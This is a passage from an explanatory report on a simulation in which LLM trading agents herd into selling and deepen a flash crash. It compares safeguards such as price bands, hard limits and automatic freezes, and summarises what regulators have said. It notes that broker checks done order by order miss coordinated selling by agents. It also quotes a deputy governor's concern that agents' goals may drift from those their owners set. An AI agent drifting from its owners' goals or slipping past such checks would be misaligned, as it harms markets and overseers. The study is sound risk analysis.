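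| Set-up | False headline | Moderate sale over ten minutes | Crash the size of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents, no safeguard | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Exchange price bands and pauses | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Hard limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| News needs a second source | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |

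Limit-up-limit-down, the exchange safeguard in the table, did not pause trading after the false headline in any of 300 runs, which covered all three models with 200 and 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average price that sets the band fell along with the market. A fall of 8.2 percent in four minutes is about 2 percent a minute, roughly the slowest steady fall that the band can stop. In the crash the size of the one in 2010, the rule paused trading about twice per run but removed only about half of the damage that the agents added.

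A hard limit helped only if it made an agent stop trading. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with a stop-loss, which sells the position after a 3 percent loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past their own limits, as happened with Chicago's stop orders in May 2010.

Faster agents also made the crash worse. When they decided once a minute instead of every four minutes, the crash grew from 17.3 to 35.9 percent, because the agents sold more of their shares while the price was still falling. With the freeze and hard limits in place, the crash stayed close to 9.2 percent.

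The market access rule might not catch this kind of selling. An order for 300 shares at $100 is worth only $30,000, and every customer owns the shares being sold. A broker that checks each order and each customer separately would find nothing wrong. To detect the problem, it would have to add up the orders from all its customers' agents in the same stock.

### How far to trust the simulation

The safeguards work partly because of how the model is built, since agents can't deepen a crash while a freeze stops them from trading. The simulation also provides evidence that a simple trigger can act early enough, and an estimate of how often it goes off needlessly. In a calm hour, the freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Large jumps are more common in real share prices than in the model's random noise, so needless freezes would probably be more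 common in real markets.

In 2010, many firms' automatic pauses removed buyers from the market and left the sellers. A freeze on AI agents could have the same effect if the agents had become an important group of buyers. A freeze could not do this in the simulation, because the value traders kept buying whatever happened. But a real market would also contain firms looking for predictable sellers to buy from, and their buying might soften the crash.

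The number of agents needed for a crash depends on Wang and Saxena's assumptions too. Their market resembles that of a thinly traded share. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash after the headline in every run. That is about 1 percent of Robinhood's agent accounts, but all 1,500 would have to own the same share and follow the same model. The number also depends on timing. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13 percent of runs, although 600 did in 97 percent.

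Other checks support the main result. Crashes were about as frequent when Luna made live decisions as when the simulation used the table of measured answers. The agents deepened the 2010-sized crash by at least 3.5 percentage points in all 15 variations that Wang and Saxena tried, including different levels of market depth and a mixture of the three models. The mixture reduced the crash from 17.3 to 12.8 percent.

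The most important restriction for the argument about narrowness is that the agents could only buy, sell or hold one share, so a freeze stopped them completely. The experiment shows that general models in a narrow job can cause a crash much like the one in 2010, and that safeguards outside the model can contain it. It can't show what an agent with access to other markets would do during a freeze. Testing that would require at least a second market in the simulation and agents that can choose between them.

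### What regulators have said

In April 2025, the Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that more advanced AI trading could lead firms to take similar positions and behave alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. It added that autonomous AI trading did not yet appear to be in widespread use. About half of the financial firms in the Bank's 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI they were using.

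A committee of the British Parliament accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed in a letter that the committee published in April 2026. The Bank was already running simulations of AI risks, with a focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, went further in her 30 June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). She said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that respond alike to the same trigger "could amplify volatility in stress", especially if their goals drift from those their owners set. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to find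 out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

Wang and Saxena cite this speech as a warning that AI agents could trigger a market meltdown, but the speech itself is more tentative. Breeden asked whether markets need safeguards like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden also asked whether designers could build public policy aims into the agents' goals. The events of 2010 and 2012 support putting safeguards outside the agent, since the only internal limit that mattered in Knight's router was faulty.

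Breeden also said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that human approval of every action was unrealistic. In the Reuters report *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers interpreted this as a possible shift by the Bank, which had for years considered the existing rules sufficient. Knight's experience supports Breeden's doubt about human approval, since its staff could not keep up with even one faulty router.

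On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, with 13 questions about brokers that let customers connect AI agents to their accounts (Foster and Sherman, 2026). These brokers state in their disclosures that they may not control, supervise or monitor the agents. The House members asked whether a customer's choice to use an outside agent reduces any of the broker's legal duties. It should not reduce the broker's duties under the market access rule, because the broker generally has to control its own checks.

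Foster and Sherman also asked whether the SEC had studied herding, and whether it had required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order size. The Flash Crash and the Knight loss help in judging these limits, although neither the letter nor Breeden's speech mentions either event. A cap on order size would have done little on either day, but a working position limit would have stopped Knight. A position limit would do less against herding, because each customer's position may be small and the danger comes from hundreds of agents selling at once.
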